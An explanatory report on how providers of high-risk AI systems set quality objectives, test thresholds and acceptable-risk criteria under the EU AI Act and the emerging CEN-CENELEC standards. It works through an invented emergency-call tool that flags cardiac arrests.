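# Quality Objectives, Safety Thresholds and Risk Metrics for AI Systems under the EU AI Act

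## What the AI Act asks of providers, and where the standards stand

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its requirements apply in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels: nine banned practices; high-risk systems, which must meet detailed requirements; systems such as chatbots, whose users must be told they are dealing with a machine; and everything else, which the Act mostly leaves unregulated. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the large models that many other products run on.

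Most of the Act's requirements apply to high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must set measurable goals, fix limits and then test against them, judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking after release. The Act gives almost no numbers for these tasks. For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" both from software that ranks job applicants and from software that listens to emergency calls. The provider must work out what that level is and be ready to defend it to an authority.

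### Which systems are high-risk

A system becomes high-risk either through the product it belongs to or through the use it serves.

The products are those in Annex I, a list of EU safety laws on goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, tightened the Act's definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift does not count, unless a malfunction could hurt someone. The amendment also means that the Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery,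 and the Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery law.

Annex III lists the uses, which cover biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Point 5, in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid.

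Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The provider must still document that judgement and register the system. The Commission's guidelines on classification cover, among other matters, how far a human decision-maker takes a system out of the high-risk class. They were still a draft in June, when the law firm Arthur Cox described them in its *EU AI Act* (2026).

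### An emergency-call tool

In an invented example of a system of a kind listed in Annex III, a company sells software that listens to emergency calls and flags possible cardiac arrests to a human dispatcher, who decides what to do. The dispatch centre takes 100,000 calls in a year, and 1,000 of them concern cardiac arrests. The software flags 850 of those and misses 150. It also flags 2,970 calls in which nobody is in cardiac arrest.

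| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |
| Any other call | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| All calls | 3,820 | 96,180 | 100,000 |

Could the company argue that a human decides, so the tool is merely preparatory? Probably not. The whole point of a flag is to change how the dispatcher handles the call, and a wrong one can cost a life. (Software like this might also count as a medical device. The example leaves that aside, but a provider in that position would follow the assessment procedure of the medical devices law.)

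The company is the provider because it develops the AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The ambulance service that runs the dispatch centre is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not for private purposes. An ambulance service that built its own tool and put it into service under its own name would be both.

The intended purpose is the use, context and conditions for which the provider says the system is meant. CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, repeats the Act's definition, which counts sales material as well as the instructions for use. If the company's manual limits the tool to calls in Dutch but its brochure promises "any language", the company has given conflicting accounts of the intended purpose. The Act also defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended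 purpose, so a figure such as 850 out of 1,000 means little until the provider has settled which calls, callers and languages it covers.

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It does not define hazard, but the CEN draft defines it as a potential source of harm. In the draft, harm includes injury and interference with fundamental rights. For the emergency-call tool, a missed cardiac arrest is a hazard, and the harm is the death or brain damage that follows if nobody starts chest compressions in time. The 150 misses would cause fewer than 150 deaths, because a dispatcher will recognise some of those arrests unaided and some patients would die whatever the tool did. False flags are also a hazard, because an ambulance sent to someone who has fainted is not available for anyone else.

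### How the requirements fit together

All five of the Articles that matter most here apply to the missed arrests. Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge the residual risk (what remains after those measures) acceptable. The provider must also test the tool against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand, so it has to decide before seeing the test results how many missed arrests it will tolerate. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, maintained consistently throughout the tool's life.

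Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the tool's level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, so the ambulance service will know before it buys the tool that it misses some arrests, and roughly how many. Once the tool is in use, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on its performance, and any findings feed into the risk assessment under Article 9. Article 17 requires a quality management system that documents the provider's policies, procedures and responsibilities for meeting the Act, including who runs the tests and who acts when the misses increase.

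No outside body checks any of this for the emergency-call tool before release. Providers of most Annex III systems assess their own conformity, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark and enter the system in an EU database. National market surveillance authorities can demand the file afterwards, and providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

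### Results in the law, methods in the standards

This division of labour comes from EU product-safety law, which has worked this way since the 1980s. The legislature states the result a product must achieve. Standards bodies then write methods for achieving it, which they can revise without amending the law.

The methods for the AI Act come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose members are national standards bodies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the process. The Commission sends the organisations a request, which for the Act covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards. National bodies comment on each draft in an enquiry, and the final text goes to a vote. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not write the standards. After a standard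 is published, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

That citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a provider following the harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. In practice, this shifts the burden of proof. If the emergency-call company keeps its logs as a cited standard prescribes, an authority that finds them inadequate has to show why. Without such a standard, the company has to show that they are adequate. Following a standard remains voluntary. An annex to each standard maps its clauses to the Act's Articles, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption covers.

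International standards do not have this effect by themselves. Many companies hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. But the European Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions not aligned with the quality management system in Article 17, so it requested a new European standard.

Article 40(1) attaches the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, and the European Commission's 2025 standardisation request accordingly refers to Articles 9 to 15. However, the one standard the Commission has cited so far concerns Article 17, which is in Section 3. The legislature seems to assume that the presumption covers Article 17 too, because a paragraph the European Union added to Article 40 in July 2026 mentions a presumption for Sections 2 and 3 together. The mismatch may never matter in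 practice, but it would still be prudent for providers to keep separate evidence of compliance with Article 17.

### The calendar

The high-risk requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. In the preamble, the European Union blamed the delay on late standards and the late establishment of national authorities. The amended Article 113 does not provide for another postponement if the standards are still not ready.

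Article 72, on monitoring after release, is not in the sections that the Omnibus postponed. On a plain reading, it has applied since August 2026 but does not yet cover any systems, because the rules that make a system high-risk have not taken effect. The Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers need a plan.

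Under Article 111, the Act applies to systems placed on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. If one unit was sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that sold its first emergency-call tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the high-risk requirements. But if the system is intended for public authorities, as most dispatch software presumably is, the provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed.

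### Where each standard stands

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to address the delay, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That quarter is nearly over, and only the quality management standard is complete. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* presents it as the first standard in support of the Act. The Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert.

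The rest are drafts, as the prefix "prEN" indicates. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists most of them by title. Besides the logging text, CEN has sent its members drafts on risk management (CEN's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN's *prEN 18282*, 2026). National bodies then hold their own consultations. The German body, DIN, announced one on risk management in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and another on human oversight in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Other parts of the latter series have only a project entry, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*.

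| Standard | Subject and Article | Status in early December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management (17) | Adoption 12 July 2026; citation 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management (9) | Enquiry from May 2026; German consultation 11 September to 11 November 2026 | CEN, DIN |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging (12) | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; planned publication 30 May 2027 | CEN |
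| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency (13) | German draft edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight (14) | German consultation until 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy (15) | German project start 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness (15) | German project start 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (15) | Enquiry from May 2026 | CEN |
| prEN 18283 | Bias (10) | In development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
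| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets (10) | In development in July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

Work on accuracy is among the furthest behind, although it is the subject on which providers most need help with numbers. Accuracy once shared Part 2 of the 18229 series with robustness, and DIN still lists that part under the old title, although the part now covers transparency. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. At that pace, a logging standard published on schedule at the end of May 2027 would be cited around September, leaving providers of Annex III systems one quarter to adapt. The accuracy standard became a separate project only in August 2026 and will have trouble being ready in time.

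Even if the accuracy standard arrives on time, it would leave open the main question of how much error is acceptable in a given use. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the standard will offer terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and will not be specific to any sector. Because it has to cover exam scoring and border control as well as emergency calls, it can hardly set the share of cardiac arrests that a tool may miss. The standard-setting process has also drawn criticism for its lack of openness, most recently in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

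### Working without a standard

Where no harmonised standard exists, the provider must still meet the requirement by its own method and explain that method in writing. Under Article 17, its quality management system must list the technical specifications it applies and, where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement or the provider does not follow them in full, how it will comply. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe in detail the solutions adopted and list any other standards applied. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years after the system is placed on the market.

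A provider can borrow from international standards, practice in related fields such as medical devices, or the European drafts. None of these brings a presumption of conformity, and the drafts are unreliable because they are unfinished; the cover of the logging draft carries a warning that it may change without notice. If the standards bodies deliver late or inadequate standards, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption as a cited standard. A provider that departs from these specifications must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

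The gap in standards also prevents some providers from assessing their own systems, which is cheaper. A company that sells remote biometric identification may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to carry out the assessment. A similar condition applies to makers of Annex I products whose sector law allows self-assessment if they follow standards. They keep that option only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

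The emergency-call company can assess itself with or without a standard, so the lack of one mostly means that it has to justify its own choices. It has to choose a measure of accuracy, decide before testing how many cardiac arrests in 1,000 it will accept missing, and record its reasons clearly enough for a sceptical official to follow. If it accepts 150, it has to explain in the file why that number is appropriate when a missed arrest can kill someone.

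## What a quality objective is

Under EN 18286, the quality management standard, a provider sets quality objectives, which are measurable goals meant to ensure that legal requirements stay met throughout the system's life. For example, the emergency-call company has decided how many cardiac arrests its tool may miss, and someone has to notice if the tool starts to miss more. A quality objective for this could be "In each year of use, the tool flags at least 80% of cardiac arrests."

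The clause numbers and quotations below come from the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), because it is free to read in full, while providers have to buy the published standard, EN 18286:2026. Some of the wording has since changed. The draft's scope included the "improvement" of a quality management system. The final scope, as listed in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *EN 18286* (2026), omits that word and adds that the standard is mainly for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service. A provider that wants the presumption of conformity should check each clause against the published edition.

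### Quality as compliance

Under ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, quality includes what customers want. Its accompanying vocabulary, CEN's *Quality management* (2026), refers to the "needs and expectations" of customers and other interested parties, and to their satisfaction with the product. A company with an ISO 9001 system could reasonably adopt the objective that nine in ten dispatch centres renew their contracts.

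The draft standard EN 18286 defines quality as a set of characteristics that fulfils regulatory requirements, including their protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. This definition adapts ISO's by adding the word "regulatory". It also removes "degree of", so a system either meets the requirements or fails them. The draft takes "generally implied" out of the definition of a requirement, which excludes customer expectations that no law requires. The standards expert Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this surprises many people who are new to regulatory quality systems.

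ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, lets an organisation set its own objectives for AI and select measures from a list of controls. According to Smith, a harmonised standard may not leave such choices to the provider. EN 18286 borrows its clause on objectives from ISO/IEC 42001 but changes the criteria to suit its regulatory purpose. The law firm CMS notes in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that both ISO standards concentrate on the organisation, while the draft of EN 18286 concentrates on whether each AI system conforms. Certification to either ISO standard is therefore weak evidence that a particular AI system detects enough cardiac arrests.

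The provider cannot leave accuracy out, but it chooses the figure, since Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level. Defining quality as compliance gives an auditor something definite to check when the law is precise, as with the deadline for reporting a death. When the law is vague, the definition is nearly circular, and a provider could write "our objective is to comply with Article 15" without deciding what level is appropriate. The word "measurable" rules that out, because the provider has to turn "appropriate" into something it can observe.

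The draft allows a provider to build the requirements into a system it already runs, without setting up a second quality department. That system could be one under ISO 13485, the quality standard for medical devices. The provider can still use it to pursue customer satisfaction, as long as it keeps the legal goals identifiable.

### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 lists thirteen points that the quality management system must cover. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 17* page, the first four are the compliance strategy, including how the provider handles modifications; the design of the system; its development and quality control; and tests before, during and after development. The other nine are technical specifications, data management, the risk management system, monitoring after release, the reporting of serious incidents, communication with authorities and others,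 record-keeping, resources, and a framework that makes managers and staff accountable for all of these points.

Quality objectives come from the standard and are not on the list, and even the standard links them to the law only indirectly. Annex ZA of the draft, which maps clauses to Articles, omits clause 5.2 on the quality policy and clause 6.2 on quality objectives. It does include clause 5.1, which requires top management to ensure that objectives exist, and the clauses on documenting and monitoring them.

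So a provider that does not use the standard can probably satisfy Article 17 without calling anything a quality objective. It would still need the thresholds and accuracy figures that Articles 9 and 13 require, which are much the same content under other names. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, is a guide to Article 17 and includes a self-assessment questionnaire.

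According to the same table, the presumption of conformity covers Article 17(1), Article 72 on monitoring and the first sentence of Article 11(1) on technical documentation, but not Article 15. An authority could therefore accept that the emergency-call company set its 80% objective by a proper procedure and still find 80% too low. For the point on risk management, the presumption holds only if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9, and no cited standard yet describes one.

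The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 17(2), giving small providers some relief. Under the new wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider implements the thirteen points in proportion to its size, but must keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. In a company of five, one person might run the tests and also handle complaints, but the company's size would not justify missing more cardiac arrests.

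### From policy to evidence

The draft links top management's intentions to individual test results through a series of steps. It assigns the first two steps to top management and requires the provider to assign the rest, so the job titles in the table for those remaining steps are only examples.

| Step | Who is responsible | What the provider documents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality policy (clause 5.2) | Top management | The policy, in the quality management documentation |
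| Quality objective (6.2) | Top management ensures that it exists; an assigned role pursues it, such as the head of clinical safety | The objective, in the quality management documentation |
| AI system requirement (8.3) | An assigned role, such as the product manager | The requirements and the results of their review |
| Specification (8.3) | An assigned role, such as the lead engineer | The specification, in the technical documentation |
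| Test plan (8.4) | An assigned role, such as the test manager | Methods, test conditions and limits for acceptance |
| Evidence (8.4) | An assigned role, such as the test manager | Results, conclusions and any necessary action |

The quality policy sets out the company's intentions and direction, and need not include any numbers. It must commit the company to meeting the applicable requirements and provide a framework for setting objectives. Managers must communicate it to the relevant staff.

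Quality objectives make the policy specific. The provider sets them "at relevant functions, levels and processes", so the support desk can have objectives as well as the software. The provider must also plan how to achieve each objective, including what to do at each stage of the system's life and who will do it.

AI system requirements translate the law into explicit features that engineers can design for. They cover accuracy, robustness, human oversight and the other subjects of Articles 9 to 15, along with any measures that the risk assessment calls for. They must be complete, unambiguous and consistent, but they can easily conflict. For example, if the company makes its tool more sensitive to catch more cardiac arrests, the tool will also raise more false flags, so "miss no arrests" and "raise at most 3,000 false flags a year" may be impossible to meet together. The provider must review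 the requirements before release and check, among other things, that it can meet them.

A specification describes, in verifiable terms, the design meant to meet the requirements. The test plan sets out how to check it. For each test, the provider must define "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the result, and describe the conditions well enough for someone else to repeat the test.

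The draft distinguishes verification, which establishes that the system meets its specifications, from validation, which establishes that it can do what its intended purpose requires when people use it according to the instructions. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the provider wrote the wrong specifications. The provider must complete validation before release, and again for later modifications, even those that are not substantial.

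The draft also requires roles to be traceable to the policy and the objectives, and one specific role to be accountable for running the risk management system and approving the measures that reduce risk. The company may pay an outside laboratory to run its tests, but it remains responsible for those tests.

The draft makes it awkward to decide where to record the quality objectives. It requires the quality management documentation to describe them and to be common to all of a provider's AI systems, yet clause 6.2 refers to "each AI system's" objective. This will hardly affect a company with one product, but a company with ten could put the rule for setting objectives in the common documentation and the figures in a controlled annex, with a reference to each product's technical file. The draft does not prescribe this solution, and the published standard may have removed the problem.

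### What a quality objective is not

Quality objectives are usually easy to tell apart from business targets. It helps to ask whether missing the target would put compliance with a legal requirement at risk. Selling the tool to twenty dispatch centres has no bearing on any legal requirement, so it is a business target. Cutting false flags by a third is harder to classify. If false flags only wasted dispatchers' time, reducing them would be just a customer's wish. But a false flag can also tie up an ambulance that somebody else needs, so the target may also protect health and safety.

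An objective is easier to confuse with an AI system requirement, because both derive from the law and may contain the same number. A requirement describes the product. For example, the tool may have to handle calls over a poor mobile connection, which testers can check before release. An objective commits the provider for as long as anyone uses the tool. Suppose that three years after release, changes to the telephone network distort speech in a way nobody foresaw. The tool may still pass every test in its original file while the share of arrests it flags falls below 80%.

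An acceptance limit is the value a metric must reach for a test to count as passed. It applies to a specific test on a specific set of calls, and it can differ from the figure in the objective. A test covers only a sample of calls, so a company that wants to be confident of 80% in use may have to set the limit above 80%.

Clause 6.1 of the draft covers risks to the management system itself, which, according to a note, should not be confused with the risks that the AI system poses to people. Suppose the ambulance service never tells the company which callers turned out to have had a cardiac arrest. This harms no caller directly, but the company cannot calculate how many arrests the tool missed, so it could fall short of its objective for years without knowing. The draft lists the need for information from other parties among the matters to consider here, along with the provider's resources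 and expertise. The company would respond with an action, such as adding a contract clause that obliges the ambulance service to share outcomes.

### Hard cases

"No discrimination" mostly restates the law, and nobody could verify it without knowing which callers to compare and what difference to look for. The company could promise that the share of arrests its system flags among callers with a foreign accent will stay within a stated number of percentage points of the share among other callers. It would then have to justify that number. It could also set an objective for its own conduct, such as "consult patient and migrant organisations before each major release". Annex A of the draft, which is guidance, recommends consulting the people whom a system may affect. This objective is easy to verify, but meeting it would prove only that the consultation took place.

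"Accuracy above 95%" has the opposite problem. It has a number, and the emergency-call tool meets it: the tool handles 96,880 of 100,000 calls correctly, or 96.9%. But a tool that never raised a flag would be right about all 99,000 calls without a cardiac arrest and score 99%, while missing every patient it was supposed to find. The goal is measurable, but reaching it does nothing to keep a legal requirement met, so it fails the second half of the definition. (It also omits the period and the kinds of call it covers, which would be easier to repair.)

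"All complaints answered in ten days" can qualify as a quality objective, even though it concerns a process and not the software, because complaints are one of the sources a provider draws on for monitoring. The draft defines a complaint as a statement that an AI system breaks the applicable requirements or has caused or is causing harm, so a ten-day target for queries about invoices would not qualify. The objective is still poorly worded, because an automatic acknowledgement would count as an answer and ten days is too long for the worst cases. If the system may have contributed to a death, the provider must report it to the authorities immediately, and within ten days at the latest, so a company that first reads such a complaint on the tenth day may already be late. A better objective would be that a named person decides within one working day whether a complaint describes a possible serious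 incident.

The draft permits some objectives that contain no number, such as "a dispatcher can dismiss any flag, and the instructions for use explain how". The definition calls for a "measurable" goal, but the draft uses that word broadly. It defines performance as a measurable result and adds that the findings can be qualitative. Clause 6.2 requires each AI system's objective to be "verifiable", and the evidence for verification can come from an inspection or a review of documents. An inspector could check the dispatcher objective in a few minutes by dismissing a flag and reading the manual. The draft gives no support to an objective such as "the tool supports dispatchers in a trustworthy way", because two inspectors could look at the same screen and disagree about whether the tool meets it.

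CMS advises companies to create measurable objectives linked to the elements of Article 17. This is sensible, but most of those elements are procedures. A company could hold every review on schedule and train all its staff while its tool flagged fewer arrests each year, so it also needs at least one objective for how well the tool works.

### The chain for the emergency-call tool

The company's top management might adopt this policy: "We release a tool only if it meets the AI Act for its intended purpose, and we set a measurable goal for every kind of error that could injure a caller." The second half provides the framework that clause 5.2 requires. A missed cardiac arrest can injure a caller or the person the caller is trying to help, so the company needs a goal for it. (A careful lawyer would replace "a caller" with "anyone".)

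The head of clinical safety then proposes an objective: "In each calendar year of use, the tool flags at least 80% of the cardiac arrests in Dutch-language calls." At the dispatch centre with 1,000 arrests a year, this would allow 200 misses, 50 more than the tool makes now. The company has to justify that margin under its risk acceptability criteria, the rules it set in advance for judging whether a remaining risk is acceptable.

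The product manager turns the objective into requirements. For example, the tool must flag at least 80% of cardiac arrests in Dutch-language calls, including calls in which nobody mentions the heart, and it must raise each flag within a set time. The lead engineer specifies a design in which version 2.3 gives each call a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score 0.6 or above.

The test manager can now write a sentence that a test will show to be true or false:

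> Version 2.3, with the flagging score set at 0.6, flags at least 80% of recorded Dutch-language calls that the developers had never used and in which the ambulance crew confirmed a cardiac arrest.

Most of the sentence prevents arguments later. The crew's confirmation settles what counts as a cardiac arrest. The condition about unused calls stops the company from testing the tool on calls the tool has already learned from. The version number and the score identify the product under test, because a different score would produce different results. The test plan still has to state how many calls the test needs and how far above 80% the result must be for luck to be an unlikely explanation.

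If the result is 78%, the test manager records a failure and the company records how it will respond. The company cannot lower the threshold to 75% and declare a pass, because Article 9 requires it to define the threshold before testing.

If the result is high enough, the company still has to validate the tool. It might ask dispatchers to work through simulated calls with the instructions for use beside them. They might find that the call form covers the flag while they type. Version 2.3 would then have passed verification but failed validation, because the flag can't help patients if dispatchers don't see it. The company would need to add a requirement that the flag stay visible throughout the call, change the design and test it again before release.

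## When a remaining risk is acceptable

The emergency-call company's objective of flagging 80% of cardiac arrests would allow 200 misses a year, and some of those patients would die. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the company to judge whether that risk is acceptable. The Act does not define "acceptable", and lawyers disagree about how far a provider must reduce a risk. The Commission has not yet given its view. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on the obligations will follow.

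### The steps in Article 9

Article 9(1) requires the provider to establish, implement, document and maintain a risk management system. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, this is a continuous process that the provider repeats throughout the system's life. Article 9(2) lists four steps:

1. Identify and analyse the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose.
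2. Estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that emerge from data collected after release.
4. Adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against the risks identified in step 1.

Estimating a risk means working out how likely the harm is and how severe it would be, and evaluating it means deciding whether it is acceptable. The emergency-call company would estimate how many missed cardiac arrests end in a death that a flag would have prevented, and compare that number with the rule it set in advance. It would do the same for misuse, such as a tired dispatcher treating the absence of a flag as an all-clear.

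Step 2 of the list covers misuse, but step 4 calls for measures only against the risks from step 1, which covers only intended use. On a literal reading, the company would have to evaluate the tired dispatcher's mistake but would not have to do anything about it. A provider would be unwise to rely on this gap, because Article 9(5) requires the reduction of risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of paragraph 2, which suggests that the measures must cover misuse too.

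Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated through the development or design" of the system, or through "the provision of adequate technical information". If a rural district has too few ambulances, some patients will die whatever the software does, and the provider need not count those deaths. Taken literally, the paragraph would also exclude a grave risk that nobody could reasonably reduce, so nobody would have to judge it acceptable. The reference to information mostly prevents this, since a provider can reduce almost any risk a little by warning people about it.

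Article 9(5) sets the order in which the provider reduces risks. The provider must first eliminate or reduce them "in as far as technically feasible through adequate design and development". The emergency-call company, for example, might retrain its tool on calls with poor sound. Where appropriate, the provider must then add controls for risks it cannot eliminate, such as a prompt to ask whether the patient is breathing normally even when the tool raises no flag. Finally, it must provide information, such as a warning in the manual that the tool misses 150 arrests in 1,000, and, where appropriate, training for dispatchers. The company cannot just warn about a fault that it could have fixed in the design.

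The provider must be able to accept both the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the "overall residual risk". The two judgements can differ. Suppose the company would accept five deaths a year from missed arrests, two from late flags and two from ambulances sent to false alarms. It could still find nine deaths in total too many. A change to the tool can also reduce one hazard and increase another, so the company has to look at the total to tell whether the change is worth making. Article 9(4) similarly requires providers to consider how their measures interact and to strike "an appropriate balance" between them.

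### Four places to stop

The strictest rule is to reduce risk as far as possible. It comes from European medical devices law, and the Commission used the phrase in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) trace its history in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, used to treat the phrase as roughly equivalent to "as low as reasonably practicable", which let manufacturers consider cost. The Commission objected in 2010. ISO and the Commission then clarified in an annex to the 2012 European edition that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce every risk "without there being room for economic considerations".

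The best argument for this rule is that it takes a decision away from people with a motive to get it wrong. A company that is allowed to weigh cost against safety saves money whenever it decides a doubtful case in its own favour, while callers bear the risk. The rule also means that the company does not have to put a price on a life.

British safety law requires less risk reduction, only to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes the definition from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*. Under that judgment, a mine owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and could refuse a precaution only if there was "a gross disproportion between them". A precaution is therefore still compulsory if the money, time and trouble it takes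 only somewhat outweigh its benefit. HSE applies the same test in its advice on cost-benefit analysis.

Sir Frank Layfield's 1986 report on the Sizewell B nuclear power station inquiry recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk and that public opinion should underlie them. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a 1992 document on nuclear power divided risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and those in between are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable.

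Risktec, a safety consultancy, gives the yearly risks of death that hazardous industries now generally use as boundaries:

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable below | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The figure of 1 in 1,000 began as a description of what people already tolerated, since it was roughly the risk that workers in high-risk groups faced. When HSE extended the framework beyond nuclear power, it received over 150 responses, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* reports that none of them identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulties. Few of the respondents were probably thinking of AI. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, a paper by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry uses the numbers.

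ALARP's advantage is that it sets a point at which the provider can stop reducing risk and requires the provider to show that it has reached it. It also spares companies trivial work, because HSE does not expect them to consider hazards that are not a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm. Article 9(2) has a similar limit. ALARP's weakness is that nobody has defined "gross" disproportion as a fixed ratio. Lord Mance criticised the test in a later appeal, the Baker case, according to SHP Online, a magazine for safety professionals.

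Railway engineers often compare a new system with an old one. Under the French version of this principle, GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new signalling system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service. The comparison does not require putting a monetary value on a life, and the provider can often measure the result. It also allows an imperfect system to replace a worse one. But it carries over any flaws in current practice, and the result depends on what the new system is compared with. The emergency-call tool, for example, could be safer than a dispatcher working alone but less safe than a rival product.

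The remaining possibility is to accept a risk if the benefit outweighs it. This too comes from medical devices law, under which reducing risks "as far as possible" means reducing them as far as one can "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio". Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit, which uses electric current to cut tissue. Setting its power too low to work would reduce the risk of burns but leave patients worse off. Weighing benefits can also make the law stricter, because a serious risk from a system that does little good may be unacceptable even after the provider has done everything possible to reduce it.

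Benefits and harms can fall on different people. An exam-scoring system might save a school thousands of hours while wrongly failing a few pupils, who get none of the saved time. Article 9 of the AI Act does not mention benefits. Prainsack and Forgó, in *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk without assessing public benefit*, criticise the whole Act for ignoring benefits and argue that this could hinder new technology without protecting the public.

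### The case against "as far as possible"

While the Act was still under negotiation, Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued from five premises that the Commission's wording was unworkable.

The Commission probably meant the phrase strictly. Its proposal copied the language of medical devices law but left out the definition that protects the benefit–risk ratio, and it had already rejected a more lenient interpretation in 2010. This is an inference from an omission, as the authors more or less admit when they write that the reason for the omission is unclear.

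Read strictly, the duty to reduce risk has no end, because a provider can always collect more data, run another test or add another check. After the change to the medical devices standard, a group representing notified bodies, which certify the devices, reported uncertainty about "where to stop reducing risk". The lack of a stopping point is the best-supported premise, and it applies more strongly to AI, where the next measure may be as simple as another month of training.

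In practice, companies will still consider cost. Some consultants told device makers to put their economic analysis in a separate document so that assessors would not see it, though this does not show how many manufacturers followed the advice.

Providers have to stop reducing risk at some point, and they will stop at the "state of the art", meaning the currently accepted level of technique. Assessors of medical devices already treat state-of-the-art measures as evidence that the manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible. But it is unclear whether standards follow the state of the art or define it.

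Finally, the state of the art is not a principled basis for deciding when to stop reducing risk. It may be just whatever large companies do, and they can change that for commercial reasons. The authors cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, a change it made to keep up with OpenAI.

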